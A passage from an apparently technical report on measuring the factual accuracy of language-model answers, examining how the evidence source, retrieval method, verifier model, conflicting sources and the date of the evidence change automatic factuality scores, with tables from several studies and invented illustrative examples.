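| Spanish | GPT-4 | 88.4 | 97.3 |
| Arabic | Gemini Pro | 60.9 | 69.2 |
| Arabic | GPT-4 | 81.9 | 90.5 |
| Bengali | Gemini Pro | 57.8 | 82.0 |
| Bengali | GPT-4 | 61.2 | 97.5 |

Checking claims against the internet instead of Wikipedia added seven to nine points in Spanish and Arabic and left the gap between the models almost unchanged. In Bengali it added 24 points for Gemini and 36 for GPT-4, which widened GPT-4's lead from 3.4 points to 15.5. GPT-4's Bengali Wikipedia score is 63% of its internet score and Gemini's is 70%, so the thin source lowered the better model's score by a larger share. The same kind of unequal coverage reversed the ranking of the two invented models, but here it only shrank the lead.

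The same researchers also measured what the rest of Wikipedia adds to the subject's own page. On a larger set of 100 biographies per model and language, access to the whole Wikipedia edition raised human scores by only about three points on average. This is evidence against the one-page limit explaining most of the difference between the 2023 spot check and the later study of Llama biographies, though the languages and models differed.

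Spanish and Arabic Wikipedia gave more accurate labels than the English edition for locally famous people, but the English edition did better on little-known international figures. Bengali Wikipedia did worse than the English edition even on Bengali figures. The 485 people in the 19-language study all had articles in every language, and many were American, so the English edition probably did better in that study than it would on a list of local politicians.

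### Adding evidence can lower a score

Chataigner and colleagues scored English Wikipedia summaries against themselves, which should have given 100%. The scores were typically between 90% and 100%. Nothing was missing from the source, so the lost points came from errors in splitting the text, finding the evidence or reading it. A system that copied the right article exactly could therefore still lose several points under automatic scoring.

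These losses can grow when the source gets larger. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They gave their verifier the five best-matching paragraphs from either the subject's Wikipedia page alone or that page plus ten Wikipedia search results.

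For well-known disasters, the extra pages reduced GPT-5's score from 88% to 76%. Across all disasters, GPT-5 fell from 66% to 63% while Llama rose from 46% to 51%, which cut GPT-5's lead from 20 points to 12. In Chinese, the extra pages lowered every model's overall score, and GPT-5's score on disasters fell from 40% to 18%. The researchers suspect that their search ranked Chinese passages badly. With only five places available, an irrelevant paragraph can push out the one that confirms the claim. BAFE checks Wikipedia and Google separately, so a poor Google result can't displace a good Wikipedia passage.

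Language also affects how well models read evidence. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave Llama 3.1 8B relevant articles in four languages. Its accuracy was 80% in English, 71% in German, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Most of the claims were false, so these figures mainly reflect how often the model chose "refuted". Translating the claims into English raised accuracy to 64% for Greek and 51% for Romanian. Part of the language gap in automatic scores therefore comes from the verifier and would remain even with a better encyclopedia.

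### Obscure subjects and specialised fields

Scores for obscure subjects are low partly because models have learned less about them and partly because the source contains less information. For rivers, GPT-5's score fell from 74% for the most-viewed Wikipedia pages to 50% for the least-viewed, and Llama's fell from 58% to 25%. Adding search results to the evidence raised the scores for the least-viewed rivers by three or four points, so at least some of the drop came from pages that lacked information. When GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall, the evaluator found support in the search results but not on the storm's own page.

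The test leaves out the subjects for which this problem is worst. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, of which 40,914 have an English Wikipedia page. Only 17,783 of those pages are more than stubs, and Braslavski and colleagues chose their rivers from these because the others had too little text to check claims against.

In medicine, an encyclopedia more often lacks details than whole subjects. It may state what a drug treats but leave out the dose for a patient with kidney disease or the result of a small trial. An answer that includes these details is more useful to a doctor but more likely to lose points when checked against the encyclopedia. A specialised corpus, such as a database of medical research, can confirm such details.

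Min and colleagues ran a small test in another field, asking ChatGPT to summarise ten research papers on language processing and checking the claims against the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in that field. Human checkers gave the summaries 66.2% and the automatic evaluator gave them 73.6%, a gap similar to the evaluator's errors on biographies. The method can evidently work with a specialised archive, but ten prompts are too few to show how accurate it would be in general.

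*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical verifier that searches both Google and PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, and takes up to three passages from each. If the evidence is insufficient, it searches again, for up to five rounds, and it may return no verdict.

Two of the difficulties in medicine remain even with the right corpus.

- *The research may not settle the claim.* HealthFC, an expert-labelled dataset that Iqbal and colleagues also used, contains 750 consumer-health claims. The evidence was insufficient for 423 of them. A two-label score would count all 423 as unsupported.
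- *A true general statement may be wrong for the patient.* Annotators judged 2,524 short passages from medical answers, first as general statements and then for the person described in the question. The two verdicts differed for 124 passages, or 4.9%. The annotators agreed only moderately on the patient-specific verdicts, so this figure is approximate.

A specialised corpus also has gaps. PubMed is a poor source for checking who founded a hospital, so a model that adds historical background would lose points there that it might keep if checked against Wikipedia. When answers mix medical and historical claims, checking each source separately and accepting support from either is fairer than using only one.

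### When sources contradict each other

FActScore assumes that the source does not contradict itself, but a larger collection of documents is more likely to do so. Suppose a model writes that the invented botanist Isla Pennock won the Kinnear Medal in 1912. The search finds four documents:

- the medal society's printed register from 1950, which gives 1912
- an encyclopedia article from 2020, which gives 1921
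- two websites, from 2023 and 2025, which copied 1921 from the encyclopedia

The verdict depends on the rule for settling disagreements.

| Rule | Deciding evidence | Verdict on "1912" |
|---|---|---|
| Any support | The register gives 1912 | Supported |
| Majority | Three of the four documents give 1921 | Unsupported |
| Most reliable source | The register is the society's own record | Supported |
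| Most recent source | The 2025 website gives 1921 | Unsupported |

"Any support" is the most generous rule, but it confirms incompatible claims. A second model that wrote 1921 would also get credit, so the test could not distinguish the two models even though at most one is right. A majority vote counts copies as independent sources, and without the two copied websites the vote is tied. A reliability rule requires people to agree on a ranking of sources before the test, and even a good source can contain a misprint. Preferring the newest source makes sense for facts that change, such as who holds an office, but for a past event it may only favour the latest copy.

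Real contradictions can be harder to resolve because they sometimes occur within a single source. One Wikipedia article gives two starting years for Tim Fischer's term as ambassador, one in the running text and one in a table. A majority vote is tied. Ranking publishers doesn't help because both years come from Wikipedia, and neither does a dated snapshot, because both years carry the snapshot's date. Under "any support", Wikipedia's faulty sentence about the *Kick* awards is enough to confirm the false claim. Common sense sometimes settles the matter. Braslavski and colleagues found the Chicago River listed as 156 miles long in Wikipedia and 1.6 miles long in Wikidata, and identified the Wikidata figure as the error.

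Evaluators handle conflicting evidence in different ways. The verifier in the RiDiC study applies an "any support" rule, under which a claim needs support from at least one paragraph. VeriScore counts conflicting results as unsupported, and OpenFC has a separate label for them. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web-search systems, has no fixed preference for official sources and no label for unresolved conflicts, so a language model must weigh the cited pages and choose one of the usual verdicts. *CLEAR* (2026), a system for medical questions, gives its verifier information on the quality of each source and lets it request another search when the evidence is inconsistent.

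Letting a language model decide between conflicting sources is risky because repetition can influence its choice. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested models on conflicting tables, for example one from a civil registry and two from social media users. In some versions, the second social media table repeated the first under the same user name. Telling Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition weakened their bias toward repeated information but did not remove it.

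Clear conflicts seem to be fairly rare. The seven conflicting cases in the VeriScore sample were about 2% of its claims. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) flagged 2.69% of the facts in a very large collection built from Wikidata as potential conflicts. At these rates, the rule for counting conflicting claims would move a score by two or three points, which is far less than a switch from Wikipedia to the web but as large as many reported differences between models. Evaluators would do better to publish the share of conflicting claims separately, so that readers can see whether a model's lead depends on how those claims were counted.

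Biswas (2026) points out in *Contradiction to Consensus* that most automatic claim-checking systems use one source and ignore its disagreements with others. Combining sources improved verification in tests on four datasets with five models. Evaluators who use a single source avoid many contradictions only because they never see the documents that disagree.

### Circular evidence

A model that copies the pages used to judge it will score well even where those pages are wrong. PerplexityAI's false claim about the *Kick* awards is probably an example.

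A model that copies errors from the evaluator's source can outscore an equally accurate model that doesn't. Suppose that 80% of each model's claims are true and the evaluator confirms 95% of those. One model makes its own mistakes, and the evaluator wrongly confirms 5% of them. The other model copied half of its false claims from the source, so the evaluator confirms all of those, along with 5% of the rest. The first model scores 77% and the second 86.5%, and the difference comes entirely from the errors that the second model shares with the source. Evaluators can reduce this problem by excluding the pages that the model opened while writing, but this doesn't help with errors that the model learned from the same pages in training.

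Machine-written evidence also makes scoring circular. Vu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 write a question for each claim and then background text to answer it, which nobody checked. Gemini Pro then judged the claim using that text and Wikipedia passages. For GPT-4's Spanish biographies, accuracy rose from 74.0% with Wikipedia alone to 91.9% with both, slightly above the 89.9% with Google.

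This is a weaker argument for machine-written evidence than it looks, because the internet supported 97.3% of the claims in those biographies, so a verifier that approved every claim would have been 97.3% accurate. The rate at which the verifier approved claims that the native speakers could not confirm on the internet is more informative, and it can be calculated from the study's error counts.

| Biographies | Wikipedia (%) | Wikipedia and GPT-4's text (%) | Google (%) |
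|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, by Gemini Pro | 18 | 33 | 45 |
| Spanish, by GPT-4 | 30 | 79 | 59 |
| Arabic, by Gemini Pro | 15 | 18 | 37 |
| Arabic, by GPT-4 | 21 | 36 | 63 |
| Bengali, by Gemini Pro | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| Bengali, by GPT-4 | 8 | 28 | 52 |

In all three languages, using GPT-4's text as evidence raised the verifier's approval of unconfirmed claims more for GPT-4's own biographies than for Gemini's. This would be expected if GPT-4 repeated its own mistakes in the evidence, but it doesn't prove that. Evidence from Google also led the verifier to approve more of GPT-4's unconfirmed claims than Gemini's, perhaps because GPT-4's were more plausible. The Spanish and Bengali figures for GPT-4 are also based on fewer than 100 unconfirmed claims each, by a rough count.

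In a live search, machine-written pages may carry no label, and an evaluator may treat an article from the machine-written LLMpedia like any other page. Because Vu and colleagues supplied the text themselves, their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary searches return such pages. Shah's results suggest that a small verifier would struggle with a page that contained errors. When Shah altered details in 40% of the sentences most relevant to each claim, Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80% to 22%. Deleting the same share reduced it only to 56%, so wrong evidence that looked relevant did more harm than missing evidence.

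## Finding and reading the evidence

Two evaluators can check the same claims against the same copy of Wikipedia and still produce different scores. One may find a passage that the other misses, or both may find it and draw different conclusions.

### Three chances to lose a true claim

The chance that an evaluator confirms a true claim, $s$, is roughly the product of three probabilities:

$$s = c \times r \times v.$$

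Here $c$ is the source's coverage, $r$ is the chance that the search returns the supporting text if the source contains it, and $v$ is the chance that the verifier accepts the claim given that text. With values of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, the product is 0.77, so the evaluator misses almost a quarter of the true claims even though each step works at least 90% of the time.

Suppose that 80% of a model's claims are true. An evaluator's search finds supporting text for 90% of the true claims, and its verifier confirms 86% of those. The evaluator also wrongly confirms 5% of the false claims, so the score is 63%. If another evaluator uses the same source and verifier, but its search finds supporting text for only 70% of the true claims, the score drops to 49%.

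The product does not count correct verdicts reached without useful evidence. A verifier that receives no useful evidence may still approve a true claim from memory or by guessing, but it will then approve some false claims in the same way. Missing evidence can therefore raise a factuality score as well as lower it.

### ChatGPT as a verifier in 2023

When Min and colleagues built the automatic version of FActScore, they tested how a verifier performs without evidence. They gave ChatGPT each claim followed by "True or False?", once on its own and once with passages from Wikipedia. They also tested a much smaller verifier based on Llama 7B. One version approved a claim only if the model answered "True" and a separate program rated the claim's words as likely enough given Wikipedia's text.

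| Verifier | InstructGPT's score | ChatGPT's score | PerplexityAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Llama 7B with passages and word test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Without passages to check claims against, ChatGPT ranked PerplexityAI last, although the human annotators had ranked it first. It gave its own biographies the highest score, perhaps because a model that writes a false statement is also likely to judge it true. Min and colleagues attribute the poor results to gaps in what ChatGPT had memorised about the people.

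With passages, the verifier ranked the models in the correct order, but the gaps between their scores were still wrong. PerplexityAI led ChatGPT by 13 points when human annotators checked the claims, but by only seven when ChatGPT was the verifier. Most of the verifier's mistakes were approvals of unsupported claims, and ChatGPT's biographies contained more unsupported claims than PerplexityAI's.

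The Llama verifier came within two points of the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, even though it judged individual claims less accurately than ChatGPT did. Its wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancelled out for those two models but not for PerplexityAI, whose score was ten points too low. An automatic score that matches the human score for one model may be far from it for another, and nobody can tell which verifier suits a new model without human labels for that model. Min and colleagues recommend running both verifiers and reporting how closely their scores correlate.

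Giving a verifier evidence doesn't always correct its errors. Wikipedia describes Samuel Oboh as a Canadian architect, but the Llama model accepted the claim that he is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, both with and without passages. The verdict was right only when the word test was used as well.

### Why the search method hardly mattered

Min and colleagues also compared BM25, which ranks passages by shared keywords, with two sizes of GTR, which ranks them by similarity of meaning. The verifier's accuracy changed by less than one point.

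This is unsurprising, because they limited the search to the subject's own Wikipedia page. They cut each page into passages of up to 256 tokens (somewhat under 200 words) and gave the verifier the best five. If an article fits into five passages, every search method returns the whole article. On longer pages the methods can return different passages, but they still search only a small amount of text, all of it about the right person. We can therefore learn little from the test about searches of a whole encyclopedia or the web.

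The search did not always find the evidence needed to check a claim. In a sample of 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT with retrieved passages, the five passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim in 70% of cases. In another 17%, the other passages led ChatGPT to the wrong answer, though it answered correctly when given only the relevant one. It misread the relevant passage when given no others in only one case (3%).

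A better search would fix only some of these errors. To reject the claim that an actor appeared in a certain film, a verifier often has to read the whole page to see that the film is missing, because no single passage shows this.

When evidence is missing, the verifier's treatment of the claim determines whether the score is too high or too low. As a verifier, ChatGPT tended to approve such claims, which made scores too high, while VeriScore's rules count them as unsupported, which makes scores too low. A verifier that relies on its training data to fill gaps in the evidence is also limited by its training cutoff, which matters for claims about recent events.

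### Searching all of Wikipedia

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured how much evidence remains after each step of a wider search. They used 293 claims that annotators had already labelled with a verdict and, in most cases, the evidence. Of these, 193 came from two versions of FEVER, a collection of claims derived from Wikipedia, and 100 came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. People wrote the claims, so the error rates may not apply to text written by language models.

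For the FEVER claims, the researchers searched a full copy of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages. For each AVeriTeC claim, they searched a collection of archived web pages. The search used both keywords and similarity of meaning, and returned up to 40 passages. The verifier, a small open model called Qwen 3.5 9B, read at most eight of them.

| Step | Wikipedia claims | Web claims |
|---|---|---|
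| Claims with recorded evidence | 128 | 99 |
| All evidence in the collection | 128 | 39 |
| All evidence among the search results | 111 | 9 |
| All evidence in the passages given to the verifier | 109 | 6 |

The columns use different standards. A Wikipedia claim counts if one complete set of the annotators' sentences is present, and a web claim counts if at least one passage is present from every page the annotators cited. Most of the loss for web claims happened before the search began, because the archive lacked at least one cited page for 60 of the 99.

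The choice of search method mattered more here than in the 2023 test. Keyword search alone recovered the evidence for only 86 of the 128 Wikipedia claims. Even so, the verdicts were no worse. The verifier was right on 118 of all 193 FEVER claims with keyword search and on 115 with the combined search.

A control test helps explain this. Pavlíček and colleagues also gave the verifier tiny collections containing only passages the annotators had selected, so the search could hardly fail. The verifier was right on 101 of the 128 Wikipedia claims with recorded evidence, the same number as with the full encyclopedia. Evidently, either other passages contained much of the same information or the verifier guessed well. Counting how often a search returns the annotators' evidence therefore makes $r$ look smaller than it is.

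The tiny collections also test the reading step on its own. The verifier received the complete evidence for 127 of the 128 claims and still gave the wrong verdict on 23 of them, or 18%. The 0.95 in the example above therefore looks high for a small model, though this test was stricter than most factuality scores because the verifier had to distinguish refuted claims from undecided ones.

Some of these errors are close to differences of opinion. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the verifier judged that it could still be a horror film, but the annotators had treated the claim as refuted. Others are plain malfunctions. For a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the verifier found a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them and reasoned that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its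 verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a safety rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

The verifier did worse with the full encyclopedia on another group, the 65 claims that annotators had marked as impossible to settle from Wikipedia. It handled 49 of them correctly with the tiny collections and only 14 with the full copy. Almost all the errors there were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The tiny collections often contained nothing about the subject, which made it easy to leave the claim open. When the verifier had pages on the right subject, it tended to give one of those two verdicts. The annotators may have missed pages that settle some of these claims, but a drop from 49 to 14 is hard to explain that way alone. In a two-label score, each wrong "supported" raises $f$.

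### Different verifiers, same passages

In an earlier test with slightly different instructions, Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten models the same passages for each of the 293 claims. Accuracy on the second version of FEVER ranged from 60% to 80%. Of the 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted, the models left between 8% and 38% undecided. Model size did not predict how many claims a model left undecided. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen left 28, and the 9-billion version left 17. Because the researchers did not check whether the passages contained the full evidence, some of the undecided verdicts may have been reasonable.

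Changing the verifier can change a score by many points even when the source and the search stay the same, and changing the model that grades short answers has a similar effect. The same verifier may also give different verdicts when it is run again. In a repeat run on the tiny collections, Qwen 3.5 9B changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims, although it received exactly the same text for every claim and its settings were meant to make its output repeatable. The changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only one claim in each dataset. Accuracy changed more in a repeat run on the full collections, falling from 57.0% to 51.6% on the second version of FEVER.

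### What web searches return

An evaluator that searches the web has no fixed set of passages, so the wording of its query and the number of results it reads matter more. For VeriScore, annotators judged 320 claims and rated each search result. Song and colleagues counted a result as useful if it supported or contradicted the claim.

The first result was useful for 35.6% of the claims, while all ten together settled 58%. Each of the first five was useful for more than 30% of the claims, the sixth to ninth for 27.0% to 29.2%, and the tenth for just 13.3%. An evaluator that stopped after five would have less to read but would miss four results that are almost as useful. The sharp drop at the tenth result suggests that a longer list may add little, although Song and colleagues did not test one.

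Changing the search query can change most of the pages an evaluator retrieves. VeriScore searches for each claim, while VeriFastScore searches for each sentence of the answer. Rajendhran and colleagues found that only 17% of the web addresses from the claim searches appeared again in the sentence searches, though about 60% of claims had at least one address in common. The overlap in content was probably larger than 17%, because different sites often carry the same facts. The two evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.80, so different pages often led to similar results, but a correlation doesn't show that the scores were equally high.

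### Short extracts or whole pages

Google's result page often shows only a sentence or two from each site. An evaluator can rely on these extracts or download the pages and search them for relevant passages. Downloading helps because the extracts often leave out the sentence needed to check a claim. In *Give Me More Details* (2023), annotators found that search extracts contained enough information to check 46% of claims, compared with 82% for the full documents.

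But the annotators also judged 78% of the documents not directly related to the claim, against 37% of the extracts. When people used either the documents or the extracts to reach a verdict, their accuracy differed less than the gap between 46% and 82% would suggest.

*FaStfact* makes the strongest claim for using whole web pages as evidence. It attributes part of its evaluator's close match with human judgments to text from crawled websites. But the evaluator also extracts claims in a new way, so the improvement can't all be due to longer evidence.

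*ElementCheck* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it changed only the evidence. Its evaluator checks whole sentences before breaking up the difficult ones. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, received 10 Google extracts, 20 Google extracts, or the best passages from five full pages. The paper then repeated each test with a second search, in which the system rewrote the unresolved part of a sentence as a narrower claim and looked for evidence on that claim alone.

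| Evidence | Supported sentences confirmed (%) | Unsupported sentences wrongly confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten extracts | 94.5 | 83.9 |
| 20 extracts | 97.0 | 89.1 |
| Five full pages | 93.3 | 91.1 |
| Ten extracts, second search | 88.9 | 48.0 |
| 20 extracts, second search | 90.7 | 56.8 |
| Five full pages, second search | 89.7 | 58.6 |

The two columns correspond to $s$ and $f$, except that they are based on human judgments of support rather than on truth. With a single search, the verifier approved nearly every claim. More text made this worse, presumably because longer text is more likely to contain something that resembles the claim. With ten extracts, the difference $s-f$ was only 0.11, too little to separate models well. A second search raised it to 0.41.

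These results favour a narrow second search over reading more text the first time. They come from a small, older verifier, and a stronger one might make better use of full pages. Some of the second search's benefit may come from asking a more precise question rather than from new evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues found no clear gain from letting their system search again, but it searched fixed collections, and their sample was too small to rule out a gain of several points.

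Another drawback of using whole pages is that many websites block automated visitors. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of the sources that search-based models cite, tried to download 396,670 web addresses and succeeded with 58.3%. Downloads worked most often for news sites and least often for forums and question-and-answer sites, whose share of the sources fell from 16.6% before the download to 8.6% after it. An evaluator that discards pages it can't open therefore has fewer sources and a different mix of them, which would lower the scores of models that write about topics people mainly discuss on forums.

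The fact-checking system in *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) fell back on the extract whenever a download failed, and it performed almost as well when it used extracts alone. Giving the verifier each passage's source and publication date also helped. *VeriFact* (2025) downloads whole pages but passes only the five most relevant passages to the verifier.

For routine scoring, using ten extracts and then running a targeted search for the unresolved claims seems the better choice on present evidence. Whole pages are most useful when a claim depends on context that no extract contains, such as an actor's career described over several paragraphs. With either method, evaluators should save the text the verifier saw, because they can't tell from a link alone whether the search or the reading went wrong.

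### A human check of 300 labels

In their comparison of training methods, Amatya and colleagues audited how VeriScore reads its evidence. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six versions of Llama. They saw up to ten web results for each claim but not the automatic label, and they could not use their own knowledge or search for more. The audit therefore tests the reading step but can't detect true claims for which the search found nothing.

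People also found the task hard. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items weren't claims, and they agreed on the support label for 78% of the claims that both had labelled. Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's labels with the annotators' on the 203 claims where the two annotators agreed, counting "cannot tell from the evidence" as unsupported. The annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. For about a third of the claims labelled "unsupported", then, the search results did support the claim and the verifier mislabelled it.

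These errors push scores down. The base model's biographies had a web precision of about 35%, so out of every 100 claims, VeriScore counted 35 as supported and 65 as not supported. If the error rates found in the audit applied to these claims, about one of the 35 and 23 of the 65 would be misclassified, and the corrected score would be close to 57%.

That figure is only an illustration, because the researchers didn't draw the 300 claims in proportion to how often each kind occurs. They took roughly equal numbers of four kinds (supported or unsupported, and relevant or irrelevant). Irrelevant claims therefore made up about half of the sample, but only about one in nine of the web-supported claims in the base model's biographies. If 75% of rejections were right for relevant claims and 55% for irrelevant ones, a balanced sample would give 65%, but the real rate would be 73% if nine in ten rejected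 claims were relevant. Leaving out the claims the annotators disagreed on probably changes the rates too, since those are likely to be the hardest.

The balance of approvals and rejections in the sample also matters when using the audit's results in the earlier correction formula. That formula uses the share of supported claims that the verifier approves, whereas the audit gives the share of approvals that are right. With 100 approvals and 100 rejections, the audit's rates imply 97 supported claims among the approvals and 35 among the rejections, so the verifier would have approved 97 of 132 supported claims, or 73%. With 80 approvals and 20 rejections, the same rates imply that it approved 92%. A correction would have to weight the audited claims by how common approvals and rejections are in the full test.

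The direction of the error is much more certain than its size. Even if only 5% of the base model's rejections were wrong, instead of 35%, those wrong rejections would still lower its score by about three points, while the wrong approvals would raise it by one.

With passages from Wikipedia, a larger share of the verifier's approvals and a smaller share of its rejections were wrong. On the 142 claims where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 76% of its approvals and 78% of its rejections. The low Wikipedia scores in this study thus reflect misread passages as well as missing information. The main risk to the ranking of the six versions is that the verifier was stricter with some than with others, and 50 claims per version are too few to check this.

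## How the date of the evidence changes the verdict

An evaluator that finds the right page and reads it correctly can still reach a different verdict a year later, because the page may have changed. Language models often write about things that change, such as who runs a company or how many people live in a city, and a present-tense sentence doesn't show which date it refers to.

### Five dates behind one verdict

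Suppose a town called Eastmere elects a mayor every May. Ruth Calder lost the office to Tom Adeyemi in May 2024 and won it back in May 2025. A language model without search writes, "Ruth Calder is the mayor of Eastmere." Five dates affect whether this claim counts as correct.

| Date | In the example |
|---|---|
| Training cutoff, after which the model's training data contains little or nothing | December 2023 |
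| Day on which the model wrote the answer | October 2024 |
| Date of the evidence | January 2024, 2025 or 2026 |
| The verifier's own training cutoff | March 2025 |
| Reference time, the date on which the claim must be true to count as correct | The evaluator's choice |

The evidence comes from three snapshots of an encyclopedia, each accurate on the day of the copy.

| Claim | January 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
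|---|---|---|---|
| Calder is the mayor. | Supported | Unsupported | Supported |
| Adeyemi is the mayor. | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Calder was the mayor in 2023. | Supported | Supported | Supported |

The verdict on the first claim flips twice, although the claim's wording stays the same. Suppose a competing model with search also answered in October 2024 and named Adeyemi. Its answer was correct that day, but it gets the better verdict only with the January 2025 snapshot. Replacing old evidence with the newest copy would again rank the two models in the wrong order.

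The third claim is still supported because it includes a year and the article still lists former mayors. A model that writes "as of 2023" therefore avoids the problem and warns the reader that the fact may have changed. Models may contain some of the information needed to tell when a warning is due. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether a fact has changed since training. On the same question about an office-holder, the probe gave a higher score to a model whose training cutoff came before the office changed hands than to one whose cutoff came after.

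An explicit date can also expose an error. In a biography that Min and colleagues checked in early 2023, PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira had become an American citizen in November 2023, which was still months away. Wikipedia gave the date as November 2020.

### Why verdicts flip

In the mayor's case, the fact itself changed. For *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) collected real cases from Wikipedia's edit history. In one, an editor raised the figure for total Toyota Prius sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so a claim that sales had passed five million went from contradicted to supported. When a fact changes, evidence from around a model's training cutoff favours that model, while newer evidence favours models with a later cutoff or access to search.

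A source can also add a fact late. If Eastmere's article doesn't mention the May 2024 election until July, a copy from June won't support a true claim about Adeyemi. Models that write correctly about recent events therefore score lower against an older copy than a newer one. The same applies to little-known people whose articles grow slowly. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, allowed for this delay when they matched questions with old Wikipedia pages. For a question about 2014, they used the first available copy from 2015 or later.

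In other cases, an editor changes a statement because it was wrong. One of the edits that Schuster and colleagues collected replaced the claim that spayed animals tend to gain weight with a sentence calling it a superstition. A model that makes a claim about this scores higher against the copy that agrees with it. The edit history doesn't show which version is right, and the newer copy isn't always better.

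On average, Wikipedia's sourcing has improved. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) reports that the number of English Wikipedia sentences without citations fell steadily over ten years. Once editors judge a source unreliable, the median time it stays in articles drops to a third of what it was. Newer copies should therefore contain fewer of the errors that older models may have learned from Wikipedia.

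New evidence can also reopen a question without settling it. In April 2020, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and in May 2021 it allowed them again because the hypothesis had begun to get serious attention. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) uses this case to show that the evidence about a claim can change while the claim stays the same. An evaluator with a "refuted" label might have applied it to the claim in 2020 and switched to "not enough information" a year later. An evaluator with only "supported" and "unsupported" labels would have marked the claim unsupported both times.

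Finally, a page can vanish, leaving the evaluator without the text that confirmed a true claim. This lowers the scores of models that include details found on only one or two sites, relative to models that keep to widely reported facts. Fact-checking researchers often run into missing pages. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) started *AVeriTeC* with 8,000 fact-checking articles and discarded 802 because the pages were dead or behind a paywall. They saved the evidence pages for the remaining claims to the Internet Archive.

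A verdict on a present-tense claim can change between two versions of a source because the fact changed or because someone added, removed or corrected information about it. Only a change in the fact changes whether the claim is true. An evaluator who has kept both versions can usually tell which happened. If the matter appears only in the newer version, someone documented it late, and if it appears only in the older one, someone removed the passage. When the versions disagree, a phrase such as "mayor until May 2024" points to a change in the fact, while a new value without such a date is more likely a correction.

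### Choosing the reference time

An evaluator can require a claim to be true at the model's training cutoff, on the day the model wrote it, or on the day of scoring.

With the cutoff as the reference time, the claim about Calder is correct, and the model isn't penalised for missing an election held after its training. This suits research on training methods, where the models have no search and often share a base model, as the six versions of Llama did. But someone who asked the model in October 2024 got the wrong mayor, and the score doesn't reflect that. Models with different cutoffs are also hard to compare, because two models can both get full credit for naming different mayors. SimpleQA avoids this by using one date for every model. The cutoff matters much less for a model with search, which can look up later events.

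Checking claims against the facts on the day the text was written comes closest to how readers understand a present-tense sentence. It is the natural choice for a chatbot with search, which is expected to give the current holder of an office. However, a snapshot from that day may lack the latest events, and an evaluator who scores the text months later has to work out what was true at the time. A fair comparison between models also needs answers from about the same time, because an event such as an election can change which answers are correct.

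Scoring against today's facts takes the least work, because the evaluator only has to run a search and read the results. It works well for claims that don't change, such as dates of birth, since the newest evidence includes late additions and corrections. For claims that do change, it can penalise a model for events that happened after it wrote the text. In the example, it would make the opposite error by crediting the older model for naming Calder, who was out of office when the model wrote. The score of a saved text can also change from year to year.

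For most comparisons of models that people use, it is best to judge a claim as of the day it was written. The evidence can still come from a later date. If the January 2026 copy lists Adeyemi as mayor from May 2024 to May 2025, that is enough to reject the claim about Calder for October 2024. But the evaluator must add the date to the claim, because a verifier given "is the mayor" and a 2026 article will probably look for the current mayor. Schlichtkrull and colleagues similarly had annotators add missing context. A claim such as "unemployment is rising" can't be checked without a place and a time.

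The date of a fixed Wikipedia copy matters more as models get newer. Min and colleagues used a copy from April 2023, about when their annotators finished, so the evidence was nearly as recent as the biographies. If someone uses the same copy to test a model released in 2026, most correct statements about events after April 2023 will count as unsupported, and models that write more about that period will lose more points.

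### Dated evidence in fact-checking research

Researchers in automatic fact-checking faced these problems before factuality scores for long answers existed. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had people write 185,445 claims based on a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia and label them against the introductions of its pages. Each label describes what that copy supports, so it stays valid as long as evaluators use the same copy. A checker that reads a current page about an office-holder may be marked wrong for a verdict that is correct today.

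The VitaminC dataset, by Schuster and colleagues, includes changes in the evidence as part of the test. Annotators judged that 107,056 of 304,671 edits to Wikipedia sentences, or 35%, changed a fact. A classifier had already selected the sentences most likely to qualify, so this isn't the rate for Wikipedia edits in general. Where possible, other annotators then wrote two claims for each factual edit, one supported only by the old sentence and one only by the new.

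A verifier that uses its evidence should change its verdict when it gets the other version of the sentence. A classifier trained on FEVER did so in only 56% of cases, and in 86% after training that included VitaminC. The classifier was far smaller than today's language models, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how they would perform. The test is still useful for catching a verifier that gives the same verdict regardless of the evidence.

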